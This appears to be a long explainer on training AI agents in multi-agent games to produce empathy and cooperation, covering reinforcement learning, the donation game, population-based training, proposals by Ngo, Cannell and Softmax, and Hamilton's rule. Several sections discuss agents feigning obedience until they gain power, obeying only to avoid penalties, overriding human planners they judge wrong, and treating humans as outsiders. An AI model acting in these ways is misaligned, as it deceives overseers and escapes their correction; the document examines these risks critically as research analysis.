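# Training AI systems in multi-agent games to make them empathic and prosocial: methods, evidence and failures

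## Empathy, cooperation and multi-agent training: the basic concepts

In multi-agent training, several AI programs, called agents, learn by acting together in a shared environment. Some researchers have proposed using it to make AI systems that care about others. Many similar agents play games in which they can help or exploit one another. The training process ranks them by a scoring rule, replaces the low scorers with slightly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats. If the games and the scoring rule favour cooperation, cooperative agents spread through the population. The proposal is modelled on evolution, which these researchers say gave social animals empathy in a similar way.

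An agent that cooperates after multi-agent training may want things to go well for the others, or it may only have learned that cooperating increases its own reward. It is hard to tell which until helping no longer benefits the agent. Even if the agent does care about the others, that concern is not guaranteed to extend to humans, because it learned to cooperate with other agents.

### Behaviour, motives and empathy

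Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, whatever the reason for it. Prosocial motivation is valuing others' good outcomes for their own sake, so that helping continues when it brings the helper nothing. Psychologists often leave the distinction unstated. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021) reviewed 273 articles on these subjects in four psychology journals and found that only 70 defined their central term. Some of the definitions they collected depend on the actor's intentions, some on the act's consequences and some on society's approval. To show how behaviour and motive can differ, they describe an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment is prosocial behaviour because it makes the superior feel better, but the employee's ultimate goal is the promotion.

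The word "altruism" is more confusing because different fields define it differently. In biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits others at a cost to itself, whatever its intentions, with both cost and benefit measured in expected number of offspring. A sterile worker ant that spends its life assisting the queen's offspring is as altruistic as an organism can be by this definition, though it presumably has no thoughts about helping them. In multi-agent learning, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), the word refers to an agent's caring about the wellbeing of others, not necessarily at its own expense. A claim that altruism evolved in a population of agents could therefore be only about costs and benefits, so the term needs to be defined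 before the claim is used as evidence about motives.

An agent can help others out of concern for its reputation rather than for their welfare, and such an agent may stop helping when nobody can identify it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play a video game in which somebody must stop collecting apples to clean a polluted river, or the apples stop growing for everyone. The groups cooperated when players could identify each other and track each other's contributions, but cooperation broke down when players were anonymous. The team then trained artificial agents with a built-in concern for reputation, mostly a penalty for having contributed less than the rest of the group, plus a smaller one for contributing while the others contributed little. Like the human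 players, the agents cleaned the river when they were identifiable and largely stopped when they were anonymous.

These agents benefited the group while they were identifiable, but the reputation term in their reward concerned their own standing and did not include the other players' apples. It is less certain whether the human players also cooperated for the sake of their own standing, and Hughes and colleagues explicitly do not claim that reputation underlies human cooperation in the game. We can seldom infer a person's motive from a single helpful act. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* gives the example of a purely selfish person who refrains from theft to stay out of prison.

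The word "empathy" covers at least two capacities. Cognitive empathy is knowing or inferring what state another agent is in. Affective empathy is having one's own state change with another's, so that the other's distress is bad for oneself. The psychologist Daniel Batson counted eight definitions in current use, and these are two of the most common, according to *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire*. The two capacities interact in people and are only partly separable, but a programmer can build either one into an artificial agent without the other, as Yoshida and Man (2025) did in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

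Their simplest experiment has two agents, each with an energy level that is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at every step and stays there until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act: it either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food to the Partner, which restores the Partner's. The run ends if either of them spends ten steps in a row at low energy. The Possessor's reward comes from reducing its "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the state it should be in. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

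- With no empathy of either kind, it rarely passed food, and runs stayed short.
- With cognitive empathy only, it could observe the Partner's energy. It still rarely passed food.
- With affective empathy only, half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own. It passed food often and both agents stayed alive, but since it could not see when the Partner was hungry it fed the Partner more than necessary.
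- With both, it passed food mainly when the Partner was low.

This is a clear illustration, but less of a discovery than it may seem. According to the researchers' analysis, eating is always the best move for a Possessor rewarded only for its own energy, so information about the Partner could not have changed what it should do. The researchers also built in the coupling by hand, so the experiment does not show whether training would ever produce it.

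Cognitive empathy can serve selfish ends as well as kind ones, and psychologists have linked it to better results in negotiation. Affective empathy is closer to prosocial motivation but is not the same thing, because someone who suffers at the sight of another's suffering can look away instead of helping. The Possessor could not look away, so it could relieve the part of its own drive that came from the Partner only by helping.

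### How agents learn

Nearly all the experiments use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that leads from observations to actions, usually stored in a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected sum of future rewards,

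r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an apple a hundred steps away is worth a little over a third of an apple now.

The reward often has two parts, and the agent learns from their sum. Extrinsic reward is the score that the game gives. Intrinsic reward is a term that the designer, or an evolutionary process, adds inside the agent, such as the reputation penalty above. The word "selfish" is ambiguous here because training pushes every such agent towards more of its own total reward, even if that reward consists entirely of other agents' apples. It is more useful to ask whether others' outcomes count in themselves or only as a means to something else. An intrinsic term can still be self-regarding, as a taste for good reputation is.

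When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so each agent's environment keeps changing as the others improve. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. It always has a partner of about its own level, but its partners vary little, so it may do badly with an unfamiliar one. Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the main open challenges of the field. Training in a population of separate agents gives each agent somewhat more varied partners.

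### Population-based training

Jaderberg and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed population-based training as a general method for improving neural networks and the settings that govern their learning. It runs a loop:

1. Train. Each agent in the population learns for a while in the ordinary way.
2. Score. The process gives each agent a fitness, meaning a measure of how well it has been doing.
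3. Copy. An agent with low fitness discards its own network and settings and takes over those of a better one.
4. Mutate. The process changes the copied settings a little at random, and training resumes.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) kept a population of 50 agents and repeatedly drew five at a time to play together in 500 parallel copies of a game. An agent's fitness was a moving average of its score in which each new game counted for one thousandth, so a lucky game made little difference. No agent could be replaced until it had about four million steps of experience. Mutation raised or lowered an agent's learning speed by 20 per cent and shifted the numbers that defined its intrinsic reward. The method is interesting here because the changes to intrinsic reward let selection act on what agents find rewarding.

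The process only loosely resembles biological evolution, because a copied agent inherits everything the original had learned, whereas children don't inherit their parents' knowledge. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training (2021)* describes the process as greedy: it selects whatever scores best at the moment, and in some cases produces worse networks than a hand-made schedule designed for the longer term. It could likewise select against a disposition to cooperate that is beneficial only once others share it.

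The loop copies agents with high fitness, whether or not they cooperate. These will be the cooperative agents only if the designer has arranged the games and scoring so that cooperators get higher fitness.

### The donation game

Arranging that is hard because of social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The donation game is about the simplest. Two players decide at the same time whether to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, the first player's first:

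| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First player helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second player helps, the first player gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If the second player refuses, the first gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better by one point either way, because a player gives up one point to help. In a single round with no consequences afterwards, a player who cares only about their own score therefore refuses, or "defects". If the second player reasons the same way, both end with 0 when they could each have had 2.

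The game meets the standard conditions for a social dilemma that Du and colleagues set out. Mutual help yields each player 2, which is more than mutual refusal (0), helping a player who refuses (−1), or taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 1 a round). A social dilemma must also include at least one of two temptations, greed or fear. This game has both, because exploiting a helper yields more than mutual help (3 against 2), which creates greed, and refusing a refuser yields more than helping one (0 against −1), which creates fear.

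Prosocial motivation changes the payoff from helping. Suppose a player values each point the other player gets as w points of their own. Helping then changes the player's total by −1 + 3w, which is positive when w is more than one third. At w = 0.5, the weight Yoshida and Man used for their coupling, helping adds half a point whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. But a player with w = 0 may also help if the game repeats and the partner returns favours. An observer who sees only one round of help cannot tell which kind of player is helping. That requires tests designed to distinguish them.

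### Cleanup and Harvest

In the donation game, an agent helps by choosing a single action, but real cooperation usually consists of a long series of small actions, none of which means much alone. Researchers therefore also use video-game worlds laid out on a grid. Two of them, Cleanup and Harvest, appear throughout this literature. In the versions Wang and colleagues used, five agents play for 1,000 steps, each agent sees only a square of 15 by 15 cells around itself, and each apple collected is worth one point.

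In Cleanup (also written Clean Up), apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a body of water some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each game begins with too much waste for any apples to grow, so nobody scores until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no points and takes an agent away from the field, where others can eat the apples that grow as a result. Harvest has no cleaning. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and once agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do so, the apples are soon gone for good. Cleanup therefore tests whether agents will contribute to a common good, while Harvest tests whether they will hold back from using one up.

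In both games an agent can also "tag" another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50. The group can use tagging to punish free-riders, but agents can equally use it for plain aggression.

Agents that learn only from their own score typically fail at these games. Success is harder to interpret than in the donation game because an agent that cleans the water can walk back and eat some of the resulting apples, so some cleaning may be in its own interest. The measures of cooperation are also rough. Wang and colleagues counted the steps an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, while in Harvest they ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its score fell below the group's average. An agent that is bad at finding apples would therefore rank as cooperative in Harvest, as would one that holds back.

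## The proposals and the argument from human evolution

Researchers designed Cleanup and Harvest to study cooperation, not to produce agents for practical use. The proposals below are to give AI systems good motives by training them in multi-agent worlds, and then to put them to work in the real one. The proposals differ on which motive to aim for. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wants obedience to humans, Jacob Cannell wants altruism, and the company Softmax wants agents that adopt the flourishing of their group as a goal of their own.

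### Ngo: human instructions inside the simulation

*Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020) starts from a guess about how developers might build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A learning agent needs tasks that get harder as it improves, and such a series is hard to design by hand. When many agents learn in one world, each agent's progress makes the world harder for the others, so the tasks get harder without anyone designing them. Researchers call this a multi-agent autocurriculum. Ngo imagines developers rewarding agents only for gathering virtual food, as a way to teach them other skills. To gather more than their competitors, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions.

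This makes the agents hard to supervise. In ordinary training, a supervisor can penalise an agent for doing a task harmfully, but Ngo argues that it isn't clear what would count as desirable behaviour in a simulated world where none of the tasks matter. If amassing resources helped an agent in almost every situation, the agent may also come to want resources for their own sake, and a short period of further training on real work (fine-tuning) may not remove that desire. If developers fine-tuned such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself, the agent could drop its old goal, or it could work out that the best way to serve that goal is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that training has reinforced for a very long time.

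His remedy is to bring humans into the simulation during the long first phase of training:

1. Train many agents together in a rich simulated world, with a simple reward that makes them compete and cooperate.
2. Have humans, or characters that stand for humans, give the agents instructions. Attach a large reward to obeying and a large penalty to disobeying.
3. Choose instructions that often go against what the agents already want, including some that people would object to in real life. Otherwise an agent could follow its own motives and happen to comply.
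4. Fine-tune the resulting agents on real work.

Ngo wants the commands to come very clearly and directly from humans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes but never made them want to do that as such, and he suggests that the idea was too abstract to become a human motivation. He hopes obedience will be easier to learn, partly because agents that interact with each other will already have many of the concepts it requires.

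Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that the problem with the company would recur at this earlier stage. Agents that start with simple drives, such as self-preservation, could learn that following instructions serves those drives, and never come to value following instructions for its own sake. Another similarly argued that selection may favour agents that obey because they expect to be killed otherwise, and that these agents would have nothing to fear outside the simulation.

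Ngo accepted the concern. He hoped that timing would help, since agents could start on the instructions 20 per cent of the way through training, rather than 99 per cent of the way through, as with a real job. He also argued that instructions can push directly against an agent's initial motives, which is much harder to arrange in a chief executive's work. This answers only part of the objection. Suppose a human tells an agent to give up its food, and the penalty for refusing is larger than the value of the food. An agent that wants only food in the short term will fail the test, but one that wants to avoid penalties will always pass.

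Two further objections are that selection may favour behaviour the designers did not intend. If a program tells the agents to jump and copies those that stay off the ground longest, it may breed agents that leap from cliffs or climb trees. And if agents obey a voice from the sky, any of them can profit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust every instruction that is not in the exact format they are used to. This pressure comes from other agents, who gain by exploiting obedience, so an agent trained alone would not face it.

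### Ngo: planners and workers

Later in 2020 Ngo turned to the structure of the training environment, using the evolution of human altruism as his model. He drew on a theory in which altruism spreads when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. People achieve this by recognising kin, watching how others behave, telling each other what they have seen and choosing whom to associate with. Ngo argued that people would have evolved to be more altruistic in different circumstances. For example, if our ancestors could have looked directly into each other's minds, cooperation would have been easier and more profitable. If they had often cooperated with many other species, we would probably feel concern for a wider range of beings.

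Ngo offered these examples only as aids to intuition. He expected that making each agent's reward depend on the rewards of others would produce cooperation much more easily. But an agent trained that way might still learn to want resources, because resources are useful for benefiting others as well as oneself. So he looked for a way to train agents whose only goal is to fulfil others' goals.

The arrangement Ngo found most promising separates planning from doing. A planner receives detailed written instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions, only short commands and feedback. The planner's task changes even in the middle of a game, so the worker has to keep listening. Each worker trains with many planners on a wide range of tasks, so it learns the general skill of inferring what a planner wants instead of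 the habits of one planner. Ngo hopes that for every unwanted goal a worker might pick up, some training task will make pursuing that goal less rewarding than following instructions.

The variety of tasks could well remove a preference for hoarding, since hoarding will sometimes lose reward. It is much less clear how variety could remove a goal of maximizing reward, because workers in this design get reward by obeying. Ngo also remarked that a worker has more reason to obey when it can see less than the planner. A worker that sees and understands more than the planner may sometimes raise the reward of both by overriding it. The incentive he describes is therefore weakest for AI systems that know more than people do, which are the systems whose obedience people would most want to be reliable.

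Ngo claimed only that the idea deserved investigation, not that it would work. He suggested testing it by placing AI systems trained in very different ways together in an unfamiliar simulated world to see whether they would cooperate. He also worried that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents and not humans, a concern discussed in a later section.

### Cannell's simboxes and selection for reciprocity

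Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) aims at altruism directly. A simbox is a simulated world sealed off from the real one. Its inhabitants are learning agents with designs modelled loosely on the brain, and they don't know they live in a simulation. The developers try out many designs, watch how the agents treat one another, keep the most altruistic designs and repeat the process. "LOVE" stands for "learning others' values or empowerment". An agent should learn to model what others want, or how able they are to get it, and make that its own aim. Cannell expects this to be possible because human brains already do something like it through empathy and love, so engineers have a working example to improve on.

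The agents' ignorance is an important part of the design, because an agent that knew developers were judging its altruism could behave well in order to pass. But the agents can still watch each other, and they may help only for the sake of their reputation, like the river-cleaning agents that largely stopped cleaning when they became anonymous. A simbox would need situations in which an agent can help without anyone else inside the world finding out.

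A shorter proposal by ozb, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, would train agents by reinforcement learning in a world whose inhabitants differ so greatly in intelligence that nearly every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one someday. Agents need resources to survive and must cooperate to get them. The rewards favour tit-for-tat, which means returning help for help and harm for harm, with a bias towards cooperating. A group of weaker agents can defeat a strong one, and the agents learn to detect and defeat newcomers that threaten the balance. When a commenter pointed out the resemblance to Cannell's simbox, ozb replied that this version was more concrete because it used game theory to design the pressures that would teach the agents morals.

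The argument ozb gives for expecting success is openly based on self-interest. Agents would learn to respect less intelligent beings because they want more intelligent beings to respect them. Humans would benefit as one of the weaker parties. This could produce very dependable behaviour as long as each agent believes that it may soon meet something stronger, or that the weak could unite against it. An agent that became confident of being the strongest would lose both reasons to respect the weak, unless training had also made it care about them for their own sake.

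In the simplest variant, which also circulated on forums in 2022, the trainer rewards agents for the success of their group. If each player in the donation game receives the sum of both players' points, helping adds 2 to the helper's own reward whatever the other player does. This removes the dilemma and most of the evidence about motive, because a player motivated only by its own reward will now help every time.

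### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded Softmax in San Francisco. The company had ten people when Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* reported on it. Shear previously co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and served as interim chief executive of OpenAI. He told Core Memory that he expects the same general principles to govern alignment in an ant colony, a human team and the cells of a body.

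Softmax set out its programme in *Align to flourish*, a mission statement from April 2025. The company holds that individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals. In what it calls organic alignment, members of a group depend on one another and adopt an overarching goal, the healthy development and flourishing of the whole group. Its main example is the multicellular body. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things from day to day, but in the company's account they share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing.

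The training procedure builds upwards from small groups:

1. Run reinforcement learning with many simple agents in game-like worlds, where each agent must learn its role from others who are still learning theirs.
2. Get agents to align in small groups, and use these groups to test the mathematical theory of alignment that Softmax hopes to develop.
3. If that succeeds, treat the aligned groups as larger and more capable agents. Their collective behaviour becomes the training ground for the next level.
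4. Repeat, until the agents are complex enough to enter into organic alignment with humans.

Softmax does not explain in its mission statement how a group becomes a single agent in step 3. A developer might merge the members' networks into one or only score the group as a unit, and these approaches could have very different effects on the members' goals. The agents also become more capable with every round, and humans enter at the end. If the agents' concern for each other did not extend to people, the developers would find out when the agents were most powerful.

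The company takes this route because it objects to its rivals' approach. It argues that most AI laboratories try to align AI through control, by having it follow a set of rules or a person's intent. In its view, this works until the rules or the person are wrong, and the smarter the AI, the more often it will be right when they disagree. Control therefore works best on weak systems, where people need it least. Organic alignment is supposed to improve as agents get smarter, because aligning is a skill they learn.

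According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, Shear wants AI systems that genuinely care about humans and can refuse harmful requests. Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* summarises his goal as genuine care for a local community in place of rigid rules. Such care would be prosocial motivation. A shared goal of group flourishing differs because it makes each member matter only as far as the group needs that member. A healthy body kills large numbers of its own cells every day, and an agent that valued people only for their use to the community might likewise treat some of them quite badly.

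### Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution

A year later Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay that Softmax published in April, applied the programme to language models. These models first learn to predict text, and absorb many human social habits from it. Developers then train them on ratings by people and other AI systems, which favours helpful and honest characters. Agarwal calls the result "cached social policies", such as protecting the vulnerable and not abandoning those who trusted you. These policies can work well, but the model follows them without working out why.

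Developers increasingly add training on mathematics and programming problems, which rewards a model for reducing a problem to its formal structure and finding the best answer. Agarwal suspects that this also changes how models reason about other people. A model may treat everyone else's choices as fixed and choose only its best response to them, even though its own choice partly determines whether others are willing to cooperate. Agarwal says the evidence, a comparison of models' answers to an online poll, is not conclusive.

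The essay's remedy is Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution (RLSE), which would train models in environments where bargaining, reputation, delegation, coalitions and the repair of broken trust have real consequences. Agarwal argues by analogy with programming. Models picked up some ability to write code by reading it, but they became much more reliable after training in environments that ran their code and checked the results. Reading about cooperation may likewise give a model only fragile social skills.

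The analogy breaks down when a model's behavior has to be scored. A program passes or fails its tests, and a developer can use that result directly as a reward. Agarwal wants to reward a model when it can "reason well about other reasoners" and stay in cooperative arrangements that hold up once incentives are involved, but gives no rule for scoring this. RLSE needs such a rule, because it would determine which agents the training produces. Points are the easiest thing to measure in a game, but a player can earn them by deceiving a partner.

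Agarwal is more specific about the norms such agents should follow. Other agents should be able to predict them, and weaker agents should be able to learn them. The norms should survive small mistakes and changes in the population, remain open to correction, and work without requiring everyone to be a saint. The last condition is sensible if some agents will always be selfish, but it shows how much the proposal relies on cooperation that benefits the cooperator. Agarwal pictures many AI systems kept in order by reputation, audits and institutions, who "supercooperate with other supercooperators". This differs from Shear's hope that AI will care about people. Reputation protects those who can report bad treatment or withdraw their cooperation, and Agarwal's essay ends by suggesting that humans may someday be the vulnerable ones.

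The essay also argues for giving AI social ability, not just obedience, because human values change. An AI loyal to what people wanted in 2026 would go wrong as they changed their minds. Agarwal compares this to a marriage in which the partners keep only to their vows as they understood them on the first day. An agent trained for social life might instead stay in contact with people as they argue and revise their views. This is a fair objection to a fixed list of values, but an agent that takes part in these arguments can also influence what people conclude. It would already need to care about people for them to trust it with that influence.

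### What Softmax has published

*Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an enthusiastic account of Softmax's experiments. It reports that small agents in the company's simulations tend to discover stable roles and align towards a collective "greater whole". The post's author is a friend of the company, which has funded the author's research. A stable role is weak evidence of concern for the group, since an agent may keep to its role only because leaving it would lose reward. To learn more, an experimenter would have to make leaving profitable and see what the agent did.

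Softmax's own publications are mainly about ideas. Its *Essays and research* lists eight pieces as of October 2026, and neither their titles nor their descriptions mention an experimental result. The two newest, by Bloomin and Shear, are "Origins of Trust" and "The Field of AI Alignment". The company introduces the first by claiming that every alignment plan ends with AI systems we trust, and that there are two theories of where the trust comes from. The second surveys the main approaches to alignment, what each assumes, who funds it and where it is weakest. Softmax's *Media* lists interviews and a July 2025 talk, which the company describes as a technical overview of how it uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. Based on these materials, organic alignment is a research programme with simulations under way, and the step from small groups to larger agents is still a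 plan.

By October 2026 Softmax was also running leagues of multiplayer games in which people enter coding agents, AI programs that can write and run software. Players can train their own models, compare existing ones or publish new games, and the company says that the cooperation and negotiation skills their agents learn carry over to the real world. Humans take part from the start, which is an improvement on having the agents meet them at the last step. However, the matches are ranked, so what the agents learn will depend on what each game rewards, and games in which betrayal wins would train agents to be good at betrayal.

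### From evolved empathy to trained empathy

Most of these proposals rely on the precedent of human and animal evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is kind, yet it produced animals that comfort each other and people who give money to strangers. If selection could do this once its subjects lived in groups, then training many agents together might do it too. The argument shows that this is possible, provided the two processes are alike in the ways that led to empathy. To judge that, we need to know how empathy evolved.

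Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal gave the leading account of empathy in *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002). They proposed that when an animal attends to another's state, its brain activates its own representations of that state and some of the accompanying bodily responses, so it partly shares the other's distress. They traced this capacity largely to parental care. Young mammals cannot feed or protect themselves, so mothers who responded quickly to their cries left more surviving offspring. Once parents had this mechanism, other individuals could also trigger it. In later work on altruism, Preston compared human helping to the way a mother rat retrieves pups that have strayed from the nest. She predicted that people will respond most readily when the victim is helpless and in immediate need, and when they know how to help.

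If this account is right, empathy came mainly from parental care rather than from a game between equals. An infant has almost no power over its mother and cannot return the favour when she feeds it. Selection favoured her care because they share genes, as the next section explains. None of the proposals above includes offspring or a clear equivalent. ozb's world contains strong and weak agents, but there the strong hold back because they fear someone stronger. The parental account is encouraging in one respect, because people would like a powerful AI to treat them somewhat as a parent treats a child, with concern that does not depend on what they can do in return. It also suggests that designers may have copied the wrong part of evolution when they filled their worlds with competing peers.

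Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, points to another difference. Over many generations, evolution built innate drives, which he locates largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These drives work much like a reward function, steering what a person learns during a single life, including whom to care about. If another person's distress feels bad from the start, a child growing up among other people can learn to notice it, prevent it and care about those who suffer it. With different innate drives, the same childhood could teach the child mainly how to get things from people.

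The word "evolution" often covers two different kinds of training. In the first, an agent with a fixed reward learns among other agents. This corresponds to a single childhood, and if Byrnes is right, the social setting will not supply drives that the agent lacks. In the second, a slower process also changes what the agents find rewarding, as when Wang and colleagues applied mutation and copying to intrinsic reward, which is a closer parallel to the evolution of empathy. Ngo's instructions belong to the first kind, as does any plan to train language models on points earned in social games. Byrnes would rather work out how human social drives operate and build something similar into an AI than rerun evolution and hope for a good result.

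### How far the precedent reaches

Humans are only one case, so their success does not show how often the process succeeds. In his thought experiments, Ngo expects that people would be more altruistic if they had evolved with transparent minds or among friendly species, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. This is encouraging for proponents, because the designer of a simulated world can choose circumstances that our ancestors never had. But the designer has to know which circumstances matter, and a poor choice could presumably produce agents less altruistic than people.

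Evidence from other social species weakens the argument further. Ants cooperate closely within a colony and often fight ants from other colonies to the death. Chimpanzees console distressed companions and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Living in groups is evidently not enough to produce wide concern, and where concern exists, it often does not extend beyond the group. The cells of a body, Softmax's favourite example, cooperate without any empathy. They descend from a single fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes, so they have little to compete over. If training follows this example, it might produce excellent cooperation without any feeling for others.

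A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* put two objections of this kind to Shear. The first was that organic alignment among humans can fail catastrophically by producing a Stalin or a Mao, who might have deceived the group by seeming to share its goals until he had power over it. The second was that organically aligned AI systems might come to regard humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the greater whole. The commenter had found nothing from Softmax that mentioned either risk.

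In the first failure, as in a coup or a cancer, part of the group turns the group's resources to its own ends. Better alignment among the members would help prevent this. The second failure could happen even if nothing has gone wrong inside the group. A body attacks parasites because its cells work well together, and closer cooperation among AI systems could make them more effective against any humans they had classed as outsiders. A developer who measured only how well the agents cooperated with one another could not tell this failure from the good outcome.

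Agarwal's essay concedes much of the general point. It calls the track record of cooperative life "blotted", and lists cancers, evolutionary arms races, mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. It adds that in a world of many AI systems, an arms race might speed up the development of abilities to defect and conceal motives, and the systems might get locked into group dynamics that are harder to steer. Agarwal replies that we may be heading for such a world anyway, and that even a single dominant AI would have to live alongside people, companies, governments and any later AI systems. This is a good reason to study how groups of AI systems behave, but it gives much less reason to expect that training them in groups will make them safe.

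Softmax also cites how often evolution has produced organic alignment as evidence for its approach. But evolution cannot make a plan and check whether creatures follow it, as an engineer can, so its lack of top-down design is weak evidence about whether such design works. Softmax's own examples include human groups such as nations and organisations, which depend on laws and managers as well as shared goals.

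Training agents this way could also take a lot of computation. Ngo notes that the last 10,000 years of civilisation make up much less than 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals. Evolution is also an inefficient way to learn, because everything an animal does in its life affects the process only through its number of surviving descendants. Reinforcement learning can use the reward from each part of a game to work out how to adjust a network, so it should need far less experience to reach a similar result. It can need even less if it starts from a language model that has already learned human social habits, as Agarwal proposes. But the agents' kindness might then come from the text the model was trained on, and human evolution would no longer be much of a precedent for it. An experimenter would have to compare the agents with the same model before it had played any games to find out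 what the games had added.

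## When selection favours helping

Population-based training copies high scorers, and in the donation game defectors outscore helpers unless something brings helpers together. Biologists faced the same problem in explaining why some animals help others to their own disadvantage. Their answer is a short algebraic argument that applies to copied programs as well as genes. Economists later asked which preferences selection favours, and their results bear more directly on whether training could produce agents that want others to do well.

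### Random mixing

Suppose a large population contains helpers, who always help, and defectors, who never do. Let p be the share of helpers. If every agent plays the donation game with a random partner, everyone meets a helper with probability p and so receives pb on average. Helpers also pay c. The average scores are

helper: pb − c

defector: pb

Helpers score c less than defectors, whatever the value of p. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers average 1.7 and defectors 2.7 when nine agents in ten are helpers. When only one in ten is a helper, the averages are −0.7 and 0.3. A helper in the first population scores much higher than a defector in the second, but selection depends only on differences in score within one population at one time, so it always favours defectors. Copying the highest scorers at every step therefore lowers the first population's average score from 1.8 towards 0.

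Making help more valuable doesn't solve this. If b were 300, helpers and defectors would still receive help equally often, and helpers would still be one point behind. Letting selection change what agents find rewarding isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues point out that evolutionary theory predicts that evolving intrinsic rewards in a randomly mixed population will not lead to altruism. That is why their experiment, described in the next section, also changed the matchmaking and the scoring.

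### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Helping can pay if helpers receive more help than defectors do. The simplest way to bring this about is assortment, in which cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would produce. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, offer a convenient way to picture it: each agent meets a copy of itself with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. A helper then meets a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)p. The average scores become

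helper: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

defector: b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, so helping spreads when r is greater than c/b, which is one third in the running example. At r = 0.5 the helper is ahead by 0.5 points, and at r = 0.2 it is behind by 0.4 points. Because p cancels out, helpers in this game don't need a critical mass. They spread even from a very small share of the population when r is above c/b, and decline even from 99 per cent when it is below.

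William Hamilton published the condition rb > c, known as Hamilton's rule, in 1964. In his version, r is genetic relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene sampled from the helper is identical by descent to the one at the same place in the recipient's genome. If one sibling carries a rare gene, it probably came from one parent, and a full sibling had an even chance of inheriting it, so r is one half for full siblings. It is one quarter for half-siblings. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

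Family ties are only one source of assortment. Biologists can also derive the rule from the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average value of a trait. According to *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), this derivation gives the same inequality but changes its meaning, so that altruism depends on assortment between altruistic behaviours, whether or not the altruists are kin. For example, neighbours tend to be alike if offspring stay close to where they were born. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, concluded from a mathematical model that this could let some forms of altruism spread from rarity even with realistic levels of random migration between groups. Reciprocity and reputation can also direct help towards helpers, but they do so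 by making helping benefit the individual who helps.

The simple rule can fail when the agents who receive help compete with the helper's other relatives. If a helper feeds its brother and the brother then takes their sister's territory, the gene's net benefit is less than b. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, dispute how much this matters. Competition hurts defectors too, and they found that environments which pit defectors against each other can sustain costly altruism with almost no kinship between the players. In population-based training, the designer decides who competes. If the designer puts similar agents into the same game and then copies the best player in each game over the worst, the benefit of grouping them is wasted, because the helpers' main rivals are the agents they have just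 helped. Comparing scores across the whole population avoids this.

### What r means for agents that are copies of one another

Population-based training constantly copies agents, but this does not by itself make r high when partners are matched at random, because r measures how much more alike partners are than two random members of the population. Suppose a mutation turns one agent into a helper in a population of 50 that all descend from a single ancestor. The other 49 are nearly identical to it, but none of them shares its disposition to help, which is the only similarity that counts. If there are k helpers, each has k − 1 helpers among its 49 possible partners, while each defector has k. The probability of being matched with a helper is therefore 1/49 lower for helpers than for defectors, so r is −1/49 and helpers have no advantage.

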